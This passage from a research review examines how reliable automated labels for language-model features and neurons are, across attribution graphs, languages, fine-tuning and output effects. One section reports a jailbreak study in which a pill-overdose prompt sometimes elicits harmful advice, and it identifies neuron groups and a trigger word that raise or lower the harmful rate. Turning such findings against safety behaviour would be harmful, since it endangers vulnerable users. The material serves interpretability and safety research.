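| say a location | 0.465 | 0.545 | 0.846 | 0.656 |
| say Austin | 0.437 | 0.665 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| Mean | 0.774 | 0.779 | 0.812 | 0.648 |

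Arora and colleagues conclude that the model is about as good as the expert at describing inputs and much better at describing outputs. But the comparison favored the model, because it wrote 20 descriptions for each group and only the best-scoring one counted. The descriptions were also scored on the same prompts they were based on. For the inputs of "say Austin", the expert still did much better than the best of the model's 20 attempts.

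The scores apply to the full descriptions, not to the short labels that readers see in the graph, and the short labels lose some of the meaning. ADAG labelled one group "Florida geography". The group's output description concerns Florida, but its input description names Tucson, Cedar and Birmingham. The paper also prints two sets of labels for the same numbered groups, apparently from separate runs. A group called "western state capitals" in one list is "Montana capitals" in the other, and "Los Angeles California" becomes "state tokens".

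Several labels nevertheless predicted what happened when the researchers switched groups off. Llama normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5% as the answer to the Dallas question. Without the group "capital city first token", it gave "Texas" a probability of 93.4%, as if it had stopped at the intermediate step. Without "Dallas Texas", the probability of "Austin" fell to 52.7% and that of "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. Switching off most of the other groups made little difference, so these two results are unlikely to reflect general damage to the model.

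The label "not[southern capitals]" marks a group that is supposed to suppress the names of southern capitals. Switching the group off raised "Austin" to 98.4%, which fits the label. But on a question whose answer is Atlanta, switching it off lowered "Atlanta" from about 34% to 27% and raised "Georgia" from about 63% to 72%. The starting figures come from switching off groups that had almost no effect. According to the group's longer description, it suppresses the names of both states and capitals, which could explain the result, but the short label leaves out the states.

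### Safety labels on a harmful answer

ADAG's most practical test used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse. The user complains about "ridiculous" advice and says they have five pills left, can't remember which one to take next and are in a hurry. Llama sometimes recommends taking all five. Arora and colleagues built graphs for about 150 variants of this prompt and divided the neurons into 20 groups. They set each group to zero or doubled it, generated 50 responses to the original prompt and had a language model judge them. Without intervention, 28% of the responses were harmful.

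Two groups had very large effects. Removing the 13 neurons in "pills safety redirect" raised the share of harmful answers to 88%. Doubling "ridiculous-to-introductory", which responds to the word "ridiculous", raised it to 90%, and removing that group lowered it to 12%. Across the prompt variants, harmful answers also became less common as the first group contributed more (correlation −0.70) and more common as the second did (+0.71). So the tool found a specific word that helps the jailbreak work, and someone could confirm this by changing the prompt.

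The other safety labels did much worse. Removing a group labelled as refusing or redirecting should make harmful advice more common, and doubling the group should make such advice less common. The table shows all seven groups whose labels mention safety or refusal.

| Label | Harmful when removed | Harmful when doubled |
|---|---|---|
| pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
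| safety refusal trigger | 28% | 66% |
| advice safety refusal | 46% | 42% |
| system-safety disclaimers | 34% | 40% |
| medical advice refusal | 30% | 46% |
| medical safety disclaimers | 44% | 36% |

Only the first group changed the results in the expected direction both times. Removing "medication safety deflection" eliminated the harmful answers, so a safety team that trusted the label and strengthened this group might have made the model worse. The standard error is around six percentage points, which makes the smaller changes uncertain, but not the changes to 0% and 66%.

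The labels may still accurately describe what they were written to cover. ADAG traced each group's effect on the first token of the response, while the judge read the whole response after the researchers had changed the group at every token. A neuron that promotes a cautious first word doesn't necessarily make the rest of the answer cautious.

Another possible explanation is that damaging the model weakens its caution, whichever neurons are involved. For 10 of the 20 groups, the harmful share was above 28% both when the group was removed and when it was doubled. Arora and colleagues did not run the same test on random groups of neurons, which would have shown how much of each effect comes from the damage.

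A similar reversal occurred in arithmetic. The researchers used 10,000 addition problems to form 256 groups and changed each group involved in 18 + 24. The answer stayed at 42 every time. One group's label, "first operand echo", suggests that the group makes the model repeat the 18. But removing the group raised the probability of "18" to 24.4%, and doubling it lowered the probability to 0.3%, so on this problem the group suppresses the echo.

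### Grouping by description

In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu use a simpler method. GPT-5 mini describes each feature separately, then uses the descriptions to sort the 50 most influential features into named groups. It assigns the remaining features in batches and cleans up the result. Annotation costs three to six cents for a heavily pruned graph and around 60 cents for one with about 585 features.

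The team compared its feature groups with human-made ones on 15 graphs for Gemma-2-2B. In feature detection, a judge reads a description of a group and picks which of ten feature descriptions belongs to a member of that group. In text detection, the judge picks the five of ten passages that activate the group's features.

| Groups | Feature detection | Text detection | Features per group |
|---|---|---|---|
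| Made by people | 66.6% | 81.8% | 4.9 |
| Automatic, 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 4.0 |
| Automatic, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 26.4 |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% | – |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% | – |

A language model wrote a new description of every group, including the groups people made, and the judge saw only that description. The scores therefore measure whether a group's members share something a model can describe, not whether the names people gave their groups are accurate.

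The feature detection test also favours the automatic method, because the method groups features by their descriptions and the test scores whether those descriptions match. People can also group features by their role in the graph, even if their descriptions look different. On text detection, where the judge sees passages, human and automatic groups of similar size scored almost the same, so the automatic groups are probably about as coherent as the human ones.

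The 93.4% for the full graph may also reflect an easier test, because the wrong options come from features left out of all groups. When the program has sorted every feature, the leftovers are mostly ones it classed as irrelevant, so they are easy to reject, but when people have grouped only a few features, the leftovers may include several that would fit.

Patel and colleagues then used 100 questions like the Dallas one, half about states and half about countries, and found a group for the intermediate place in 97 of them. In two others, the graph contained a suitable feature that the program had not grouped. In the last one, the graph had no such feature, and the program created no group for it. Doubling the intermediate group made the correct answer more likely, and removing it made that answer less likely, even on questions the model had got wrong.

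On arithmetic, the same method produced coherent but uninformative groups. Earlier work had found that language models add numbers along two parallel paths, one computing the exact last digit and the other the rough size of the sum. The method formed 1,885 groups on about 200 addition problems, and a language model judged that only 12 of their names described any step of a calculation. Most of the other names referred to a symbol in the prompt, such as a particular digit, or to a number that the group promotes. One group for the plus sign was named "plus as 'at least'". The groups still scored 87% on feature detection in a sample of 20 graphs.

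ADAG's addition groups had more informative names, such as "correct even sums" and "sums near 42". The models and features differ, so the comparison is loose, but the evidence given to the explainer probably matters. ADAG's explainer received data on how each group behaved across thousands of sums, whereas GPT-5 mini received passages of ordinary text in which the features were most active. Those passages are unlikely to show what a feature does during addition. ADAG's names were still imperfect, since the group named "sums near 42" was also active on sums near 140.

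### Swapping one state for another

Birardi and Paulo test groups of features by using them to switch the model's answer to a specific alternative. In their method, probe prompting, a language model first picks out the main concepts in a prompt and writes four or five short variations on them. For the Dallas question, one variation is "The capital city of Texas is Austin". A program then records where each feature is most active in each sentence, and fixed rules turn that pattern into a name.

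One feature shows why the variations help. On the Dallas prompt alone, it was active on the final "is", which suggests that it represents that word. In the other sentences it was also active on "the" and "as", most strongly just before "capital", so the program named it "Say (capital)". Features with the same name and type of pattern form a group. On the Dallas graph, the eight resulting groups contain 458 features, which carry 53% of the influence from prompt to output.

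The researchers suppressed the groups for Indiana in the Fort Wayne question and added the features from the corresponding groups in a Minnesota graph, to change the answer from Indianapolis to Saint Paul. They repeated such swaps for book authors, company founders and painters' first names, with two controls. The first used random features from outside the named groups, with the same number in each layer. The second used the features with the most influence on the output, up to the same total influence as the named groups.

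| Questions | Named groups, fixed settings | Named groups, best settings | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 31.4% | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors | 6.7% | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founders | 23.5% | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Painters | 4.4% | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The best-setting figures need some caution. For each swap, the researchers tried seven combinations of groups at several strengths and counted the best result. The random control had three sets of features at several strengths, and the control with influential features had only one set. At fixed settings, the success rate for the researchers' groups is far lower. The advantage for state capitals is clear either way. The paper gives two incompatible figures for random features on that task, 0.7% for the best of three sets and 4.6% for single sets, but both are far below 31.4%.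 The evidence for painters is weak.

The random features removed the original answer in 83% of the swaps for state capitals, compared with 93% for the named groups. In the other three domains, they removed it more often than the named groups did. A drop in the expected answer is therefore weak evidence for a label unless random groups of the same size have less effect. Making the model produce a specific new answer is much stronger evidence.

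Unlike the evidence above, one further test on the Dallas graph separates the effect of the names from that of the choice of features. Birardi and Paulo started from each of the 49 other states and tried to change the answer to Austin, using different versions of the groups for Dallas. They succeeded for 38 states with the human groups and 40 with the automatic ones. When they kept the human features but shuffled the names among them, so that the test picked the wrong features for each concept, they succeeded for none. They succeeded for six when they used the 100 most influential features together, without names.

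The human groups needed only four added features per attempt on average, compared with about 97 for the automatic groups. The names people gave therefore identified a small set of features that pushed the model towards Austin. This is the most direct evidence that names on a hand-made graph are informative, but it covers only one graph, and the suppressed features always came from the automatic groups.

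### Opposed members, single prompts and expected stories

A group's label can hide members that work against each other. If one neuron raises the score for "Austin" by 2 and another lowers it by 2, their average is zero, and a label based on the average will miss both effects. Arora and colleagues measured how often two neurons in the same group had opposite effects on every tracked output. This was true of 10.3% of pairs when they divided the neurons into 64 groups with a standard clustering method, but of almost none when they used ADAG's similarity measure.

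That check only catches complete opposites, so two neurons that disagree on four outputs and agree on the fifth would pass. ADAG's groups are also not sharply separated. They scored 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means a typical neuron is as close to another group as to its own. Patel and colleagues tell GPT-5 mini never to merge features that promote a concept with features that suppress it, but this depends on the descriptions being right. Birardi and Paulo's naming rule does not use output effects, so a feature that is active just before "Austin" but makes the word less likely could still be named "Say (Austin)". Listing each member's effect with its sign or steering parts of a group separately would reveal these cases.

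A group's name may also fit only one prompt. Birardi and Paulo compared the Dallas graph with one for Oakland, whose state capital is Sacramento. Fifteen features named "Say (Austin)" in the first graph were named "Say (Sacramento)" in the second, and four "Texas" features became "California" features. Birardi and Paulo regard these changes as appropriate because each name fits its prompt. But someone who saw only the Dallas graph would think the features were specific to Austin, when "say a state capital" might be more accurate. The swaps to Austin succeeded anyway, probably because other features in the groups were more specific.

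Across all pairs of states, 77% of shared features kept the same group, 16% moved to the equivalent group for the new state, and 7% moved to an unrelated group. For books, 40% moved to an unrelated group, although Birardi and Paulo suspect that their program had trouble matching literary names. Some features have several meanings and belong to a group only because one of those meanings fits the prompt. The obvious control is to check whether the same features keep their label on related prompts. ADAG does part of this by forming groups from many prompts at once.

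The third problem is that the program often has information about what the graph is expected to show. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, GPT-5 mini groups the features with the prompt and the model's three most likely answers in its input. Its instructions are to make a cohesive graph that brings out the meaning of the prompt, to drop groups with no clear connection to the reasoning, and to take names from the feature descriptions rather than the prompt. The last instruction offers some protection. But the 97 successes out of 100 come from questions whose intermediate step is as obvious as Dallas being in Texas, which any language model can supply on its own. The program is more likely to discard the features of an unexpected mechanism.

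In two of Birardi and Paulo's failed swaps, plausible labels may have been inaccurate. When they used the "company" groups to redirect a question about the founder of the company that makes Windows towards Oculus, the model produced "Rift", an Oculus product, instead of the founder's name. When they added the "Kansas" groups, the model produced Hutchinson, a city in Kansas, instead of Topeka, the capital. The "company" groups may represent products and the "Kansas" groups may represent cities in Kansas, although they warn that explanations of single failures are only hypotheses.

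One simple control would be to hide the model's answer from the program that forms the groups. Another would be to give the program features from a different question and count how often it still finds the expected intermediate step. Neither paper reports either test. Shuffling the names in the Dallas experiment tests a related question, whether the names matter once someone has chosen the features.

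Patel and colleagues also tried their method on cases where nobody had an explanation in mind beforehand. They labelled graphs for 1,000 unfinished Wikipedia passages, had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting each graph looked, read the top ten themselves, and thought two were worth reporting. In one, the text described a highway that "begins to follow the North", and Gemma continued with "Fork". Several feature groups had labels about rivers, although the passage had not mentioned water, and with further sampling Gemma wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". The team suggests that Gemma was planning ahead.

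The river labels may well be right, but this kind of search favours mislabelled groups. The rating model gave higher marks to graphs whose mechanism a reader would not expect, and a wrong label would also make a group look unexpected. The river features might also reflect a simple association, since many roads follow rivers. The team could test whether the features contributed to "Fork" by checking whether suppressing them made the word less likely than suppressing a random group did, but it reports no such experiment.

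## Do labels hold when the language, the dataset or the model changes?

An explainer writes a label from one set of texts, and people then rely on that label when they inspect other text. The new text may be in a different language or of a different kind, and the model may have been trained further. Scoring tests rarely show whether a label stays accurate after such changes, because they usually take their passages from the same dataset the explainer used.

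### One neuron with three apparent meanings

The problem is older than SAEs. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) used BERT, a Google language model, to represent each sentence as 768 numbers, and treated each number as a neuron. They ran about 625,000 sentences through the model from four collections: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a general sample of Wikipedia, and novels. The Quora questions that most strongly activated neuron 221 asked what particular songs mean. The top passages from the question-answering dataset opened with a date and reported an event. In the top sentences from the novels, a character took something out of a coat, pocket or briefcase. Someone who searched only one of these three collections would have had good reason to choose a label that the other two contradicted.

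Two annotators then looked at sets of ten sentences that strongly activated other neurons. Both found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets, compared with 4 of 29 sets of randomly chosen sentences. But the patterns differed between datasets, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns. The annotators also agreed on a pattern in 27 of 33 sets for random directions, so a clear pattern does not show that BERT uses a direction as a unit of meaning.

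Bolukbasi and colleagues' main explanation is geometric. A simple classifier could identify a sentence's collection from its vector, so each collection occupies its own region of the space. Within a region, similar sentences cluster together. The sentences furthest along any direction will therefore often come from one cluster and resemble one another, and in a different collection they will come from a different cluster.

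Some meanings held in all four collections. The researchers sorted each collection into fifths by a neuron's activation and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from one fifth to the next. It did for about a quarter of all pairs of a neuron and a common word in a single collection, and for 1.9% of pairs in all four. Chance would produce 1.7% in one collection and almost none in all four, so the 1.9% is evidence of stable meaning. However, most of the patterns found in one collection were missing from at least one other.

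It is unclear how far this applies to current labels, which usually describe SAE features and draw on broader text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that a diverse corpus reduces the risk. In that study, each neuron's top-activating prompts came from at least two of the smaller datasets that make up the corpus, though the paper concedes that a neuron could still activate most strongly on only one kind of text. SAE features can also depend on the dataset. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) describes a search for features that detect whether a question is answerable. The features that performed best on one dataset varied greatly in performance on others. Several did well on questions about equations, but only a few did well on two other sets. Combining features improved results on the original dataset but did not beat the best single feature on new ones.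 The researchers chose these features using known answers, not labels, but a label such as "unanswerable questions", written from the first dataset, would have been wrong on some of the others.

### The same sentence in four forms

When the dataset changes, the text's meaning and wording both change, so it is hard to tell which change a feature failed to track. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, separates the two by using Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet. A program can convert one alphabet into the other without loss, so the two versions of a sentence differ only in their letters.

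Karne took 300 sentences from a collection of professional translations, covering news, teaching material and travel. Each appears in English, Russian and both Serbian scripts. A language model paraphrased every sentence in every language, and native speakers checked and corrected the paraphrases. Karne ran all the texts through Gemma-3-27B and used Gemma Scope 2 SAEs with 16,384 features to record which features were active on the last token of each text.

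Many features followed meaning. Karne measured the overlap between two texts' active features as intersection over union (IoU), averaged over the model's layers. The overlap was 0.73 between the two Serbian scripts, 0.63 between an English sentence and its paraphrase, and 0.50 between Serbian and Russian in the same script. Even an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, which differ in language, script and wording, had an overlap of 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences.

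To test labels, Karne kept the features that were active on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase of a sentence. The labels came from Neuronpedia, which had them for layers 16, 31, 40 and 53 of the model's 62. Another language model removed features whose labels concerned spelling, formatting or a particular language, since nobody would expect those to carry over. If P is the set of remaining pairs of a feature i and a sentence s, the miss rate for form c is

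$$\mathrm{MR}(c) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,s)\in P}\mathbf{1}\big[\,i \notin F(s_c)\,\big]$$

Here s_c is the sentence in form c, such as Serbian Cyrillic, and F(s_c) is the set of features active on it. The bracketed term is 1 if the feature is inactive and 0 if it is active, so the miss rate is the proportion of pairs in which the feature is inactive.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic | Serbian average |
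|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 21.0% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 21.5% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 24.1% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 30.1% |

At layer 16, features failed to activate on Serbian only slightly more often than on English or Russian, and the rates for Serbian in Latin and Cyrillic script were indistinguishable. At layer 53, features failed on Serbian about four times as often as on English paraphrases, and on Cyrillic-script Serbian 1.35 times as often as on Latin-script Serbian (95% interval 1.23 to 1.48). One feature at this layer was active on a sentence about a leader named Hu in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic-script Serbian, and readers could not tell this from its label, "political leaders".

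Karne suggests that features work best on the forms of language that the model saw most in training. English accounts for 40–45% of pages in a large public crawl of the web, Russian for 6–7% and Serbian for less than 0.3%, and most Serbian web text probably uses Latin letters. The ranking of the miss rates is consistent with this, but it covers only four forms, and the crawl is a stand-in for Gemma's training data.

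The average miss rate for Serbian was higher in smaller models. At the deepest layer tested, with labels written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, it was 53.8% for the Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters, 32.6% for the one with 12 billion and 26.3% for the one with 27 billion. Karne has not run the label test on other model families or on languages less closely related to Russian.

### How much of the gap is real?

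Karne's method of selecting features exaggerates the gap between English and Serbian. Karne chose features that were active on the original English sentence, which closely resembles the English paraphrase, and used no Serbian text in the selection. Features chosen for their response to Serbian might have missed more English. Karne therefore treats the cross-language figures as upper bounds. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts is more reliable because the selection used Serbian text in neither script. If anything, the selection should have favoured Cyrillic, since every feature had already responded to a Russian sentence in that alphabet.

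The gap at layer 16 may be small partly because the features there are less specific. The features selected at that layer were active on about 22% of unrelated English sentences, compared with about 5% at layer 53, and a feature that is active on a lot of text will rarely miss a Serbian sentence. But this can't explain the whole increase with depth. Features at layers 40 and 53 were about equally selective on unrelated Russian sentences, yet the average Serbian miss rate rose from 24.1% at layer 40 to 30.1% at layer 53.

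Reading only the last token is a more serious limitation. A feature for musical instruments might be active on the Serbian word for a violin bow in the middle of a sentence but inactive at the full stop. Karne would count that as a miss, though someone viewing the whole sentence on Neuronpedia would see the feature respond. Karne compared several ways of combining tokens for the overlap measurements and chose the last token because it separated related from unrelated texts most clearly. A label test that counted activity anywhere in the sentence would be closer to how people use labels, but it would also count more incidental activity.

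The model may still understand a Serbian sentence when the expected feature is inactive. Karne notes that a more general feature may be active instead. Absorption could have the same effect if a feature specific to Serbian took over part of a concept, and the SAEs in this study were very sparse, with only 10 to 20 features active on a typical token. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) reports that classifiers built on many SAE features transfer between languages, as one would expect if the information is still present but in other features.

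Karne also read 60 of the misses by hand. In 92% of cases, the label described the feature's top-activating examples at least partly, so most labels fit the examples they were based on. But only 58% of the missed sentences contained the labelled concept, even partly. For example, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" had been active in English and Russian on a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands. In such cases the feature was responding to something the label left out, so its inactivity in Serbian isn't a failure to detect the labelled concept. Karne did this check alone. The check also didn't cover the sentences that features caught, so nobody can yet calculate a miss rate for sentences that contain the labelled concept.

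At layer 53, the ratio of Cyrillic to Latin misses was 1.35 with labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.36 with labels by Gemini. If careless labelling had caused the misses, the stronger labeller should have reduced them or changed their pattern. More fundamentally, the miss rate is calculated without the label, which only helps decide which features are tested. Removing that filter made no statistically detectable difference to the ratios. The uneven response is therefore a property of the feature, which covers a narrower range of text than its label suggests.

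The label is still flawed because it omits the limit. Two labellers can agree because they saw the same top-activating examples, and if those contain no Serbian, neither can discover the gap. Karne proposes that pipelines include examples in several languages or flag features that respond inconsistently to equivalent texts, but has not tested either remedy.

### Labels from before fine-tuning

Companies turn a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model by training it further on instructions and conversations. Training a new SAE and labelling its features each time takes a lot of compute, so researchers often reuse the existing SAE and labels. *AuditBench* (2026), a set of tests for methods of finding hidden behaviours, gives an auditing agent SAE features and labels that the interpretability company Goodfire made for the standard Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, but the activations come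 from the altered model under audit.

An SAE may still work after the dataset or model changes without its labels still fitting. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and applied them to the corresponding chat models. The share of variance that the SAEs failed to explain rose by about five percentage points when the text changed from web documents to chats, and by another two or three when the chat model replaced the base model. These increases were small enough that the SAEs remained usable.

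The features that were active changed much more. The researchers ran identical text through both versions of each model and picked out the tokens on which the activations differed most, roughly 13–17% of the total. On these tokens, the IoU of the two sets of active features ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. Each SAE keeps 100 features per token, so if J is the IoU, the number of shared features is

$$n = \frac{200\,J}{1+J}$$

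This gives between 18 and 67 shared features out of 100. The researchers had excluded the tokens on which the two models were most alike, and there was presumably less change on those tokens.

Labels can stay correct even when training changes which features are active on a passage. The model may now interpret the passage differently, activating "refusal" where it used to activate "chemistry". Or the feature labelled "chemistry" may have begun to respond to something new, making its label out of date. Galichin and colleagues give some evidence for the second possibility. They listed the 64 features most associated with harmful instructions in the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B, and only five features were on both lists. For most of the other 59 features on the chat model's list, a label based on the base model's activity would probably not mention harmful requests. However, the researchers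 read the chat model at the end of its chat template and the base model at a line break, which may explain part of the difference.

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) tracked how SAE feature activations changed during training, using separate copies of the chat version of Gemma 3 1B trained on logical inference, arithmetic, refusing harmful requests and using tools. After training on logical inference, the model's activations at layer 22 had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original ones, but the similarity of the SAE feature activations had dropped to 0.557. At layer 7, the SAE feature similarity was still 0.874. Training on just fifty examples of tool use lowered it to 0.873 at layer 22.

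The two numbers are less contradictory than they look. If two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.96, the part of one that lies at right angles to the other is

$$\sqrt{1-0.96^2} = 0.28$$

of its length. A shift of that size can push many features above or below their activation thresholds. Chopra also measured the change on text from the task that the model had just practised, where it is likely to be largest.

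Chopra then looked up the Neuronpedia labels of the most affected features and had a language model sort them into categories such as code, reasoning and safety. This assumes that the labels still apply, but the drop in similarity casts doubt on that. A direct test would be to run the original top-activating examples and some new passages through the fine-tuned model and rescore the old labels. Neither Chopra nor Galichin and colleagues report doing this, so there is no estimate of how many labels remain accurate after fine-tuning.

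Training an SAE on the chat model itself avoids the mismatch but does not guarantee good features. In *Breaking the Block*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual procedure of joining unrelated texts into fixed-length blocks suits chat models badly. When they processed each conversation separately, still only 21.1% of the features for a small Llama chat model met their standard for high quality, compared with 7.0% and 10.2% for two existing methods.

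### Long conversations and agents

Explainers usually see a few short excerpts, while the transcripts that people want to inspect can run to many thousands of tokens. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested whether a direction keeps its meaning over such a span. They trained a classifier on Gemma 3 27B's activations to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions, which gave them a direction they could call "factuality". If φ(q, a) is the classifier's score for answer a to question q, and a⁺ and a⁻ are the true and false answers, they summed the difference over all questions:

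$$\text{margin} = \sum_{q}\big[\phi(q,a^{+})-\phi(q,a^{-})\big]$$

A positive margin means that true answers score higher than false ones. The margin became negative after a short exchange in which the user declared an "opposite day" and the assistant gave false answers. The direction had evidently captured something closer to "the answer to give here" than to truth. The researchers then added opposite-day examples to the classifier's training, and the resulting direction withstood this trick.

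That direction also reversed in longer conversations. Lampinen and colleagues replayed one dialogue in which an AI discusses its own consciousness and another in which it talks about chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The margin stayed positive for general science questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic. When the script had two AIs arguing for and against being conscious, the margin shifted back and forth as the speaker changed. The effect was much smaller with science fiction stories on similar themes, and with the same conversations in a model with 4 billion parameters.

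Gemma's answers changed too. It answered 77.8% of the chakra questions correctly with no prior conversation and none of them afterwards. The direction may therefore have had a stable meaning all along, something like "what the current speaker would assert", and "factuality" may have been a poor name for it. If so, a better label would have stayed accurate, but nobody could have found it from questions asked in isolation. Lampinen and colleagues warn that SAE features may change in the same way, contrary to the usual assumption that a feature means the same thing throughout a text. But they did not test SAE features, and they used only a few conversations.

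Long transcripts are also harder to analyze, because the number of active features grows with every token. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) trained SAEs on the average activation over a whole conversation turn, so that each turn has a fixed number of features. A language model judged that these features described the general character of a turn more completely than ordinary features did. This makes a transcript easier to survey, but a more complete description can still contain wrong labels.

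Agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps, produce text that looks even less like a web page. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on live websites, where it had to choose each action from a list of available ones. In 32.6% of 2,071 steps it chose an action that was not on the list, such as typing into a search box that the page did not have. The researchers applied an SAE trained on ordinary text and found the features whose activity differed most between valid and invented actions. The top ten mostly promoted words with no apparent connection to the error.

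The activations contained some information about whether an action was invented or valid. A classifier that read them before the model had written anything had an AUC of 0.80, meaning that it ranked a random invented action above a random valid one 80% of the time. Aghzal and colleagues suggest that the SAE may lack a feature for this mistake. But they may also have missed one, because they read the SAE at layer 27, over the list of actions, and judged its features by the words they promote, whereas the classifier did best at layer 18, at the end of the prompt. The result is a warning about one SAE read in one place, and it doesn't measure how often labels fail on agent transcripts. The classifier's accuracy also dropped substantially when the researchers changed the list from JSON, a data format, to numbered lines, so a researcher who had labelled its direction "invented action" would have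 found that label unreliable too.

Templeton and colleagues give some reason to hope that labels will hold on new kinds of text. Their feature for security vulnerabilities was active both on general discussion of vulnerabilities and on code that contained one. They call this observation very preliminary, but if the pattern is common, an SAE trained on descriptions of a danger might also recognize real instances of it.

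### Does the dataset decide how interpretable a model looks?

The LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, November 2026) makes a general argument from this dependence on data. It responds to Goodfire's claims that language models' neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. The post argues that the value of an explanation lies in predicting what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, because unexpected behaviour was the original reason for studying models' internals. If researchers test explanations only on familiar text, the model may look easy to interpret because the text was easy.

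The post raises the question of what text Goodfire used and lists material that would make a harder test: patterns that the model must learn from the prompt, gibberish, strings known to trigger strange behaviour, system prompts and similar documents that developers emphasize in training, and jailbreaks. It also proposes judging an explanation by whether it predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does, which the usual label scores do not test.

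testingthewaters reports no experiments and did not know what Goodfire's dataset contained, so the post gives a reason to doubt the claims but no evidence that they are wrong. *Determine* is also too strong a word for what others have measured. The choice of text decided which meaning a BERT neuron appeared to have, but about 70% of Karne's pairs of features and sentences survived the move to Serbian even at the worst layer.

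A narrower version of the argument has better support. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) points out that training an SAE to reconstruct activations does not explicitly guarantee how its features will behave on other data. It adds that a low false-alarm rate on unfamiliar inputs does not prove that a feature reliably detects its concept. A feature that never activates on unfamiliar inputs would have no false alarms there, but it would miss the concept every time. Some kinds of text on the post's list also matter more than others. A label that fails on gibberish will rarely mislead anyone, whereas jailbreaks and system prompts are central to safety investigations. Researchers could apply the existing detection test to such text if they include passages where the concept is present but the feature might not activate.

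## Does a label predict what the feature does to the output?

A label written from top-activating examples describes when a feature is active, but people often read it as a description of what the feature does. An SAE learns the two separately, the first in its encoder and the second in its decoder. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) therefore treats a feature as a pair of operations, reading and writing, and either can be easy to describe when the other is not.

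The text that activates a feature and the feature's effect on the output can also differ while both make sense. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that is active mainly on text about business and financial competition but pushes the model's output towards war in business and social settings, as in "trade war" and "bidding war". Someone who had read only a description of the activating text would not have predicted this effect.

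### Ablation and steering

To test an effect, researchers change one feature while the model runs. If x is the model's activation vector, z the feature's activation and d its direction, they replace x with

$$x' = x + (\alpha - z)\,d$$

and let the model continue. Ablation sets α to zero, which removes whatever the feature was contributing. Steering sets α to some other value, often far above the feature's usual range. Some researchers simply add a multiple of d, whatever the feature's activation was. The formula leaves untouched the part of x that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend this because replacing x with an edited reconstruction would mix the feature's effect with the SAE's errors.

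Ablation tests whether a feature matters where it is already active, usually by measuring the change in the model's score (logit) for the tokens that the feature supposedly promotes. Raising a logit by 1 multiplies the token's odds by about 2.7. Steering tests what effect the feature can have when its activation is forced. A judge usually reads the altered text and decides how well it matches the label, as in intervention scoring.

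Ablation can miss a real effect if several features share a concept, so *Many Are My Names* (2026) instead steers each feature up and down. It counts an effect only if it also appears when the model samples its words at random.

### GPT-4's neuron labels

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) ran the first large test of whether labels predict effects. They tested neuron labels from an OpenAI project by Bills and colleagues, in which GPT-4 had labeled neurons in GPT-2 XL. They sampled 300 neurons with simulation scores of at least 0.8, which only about 0.6% of neurons reached.

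The researchers first tested whether each label matched the inputs that activated its neuron. GPT-3.5 listed words and phrases that fitted the label and put them into sentences, and the researchers searched a large body of text for other strings that activated the neuron. On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the strings that fitted its label, and 50% of the strings that activated it fitted the label. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Within this group, labels with higher simulation scores were not more accurate (correlation −0.1), though the scores covered too narrow a range for a strong correlation to be likely.

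To test whether labels predict effects on the output, Huang and colleagues swapped activations between prompts. Suppose a neuron represents years. If the prompt is "The year after 2023 is" but the neuron is set to its value from "The year after 2000 is", the model should answer 2001. The team measured how often swaps produced the answer the label predicted. They tested labels about numbers, verbs, times and places on tasks such as comparing dates and naming capitals, and swapped increasing shares of each layer's neurons, starting with those whose labels scored best.

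Neurons chosen by their labels had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones, except on numbers. Neurons chosen because their activity tracked the concept in the test prompts had a much larger effect. In the first layer, the top 20% of these accounted for 80% of the layer's effect. So the layer contained neurons that mattered for the task, but selecting by label didn't find them. However, no single neuron changed the model's answers on any task, so even a perfect label for one neuron would have predicted little. SAE features were supposed to be better units, and most later tests use them.

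### Labels written from outputs

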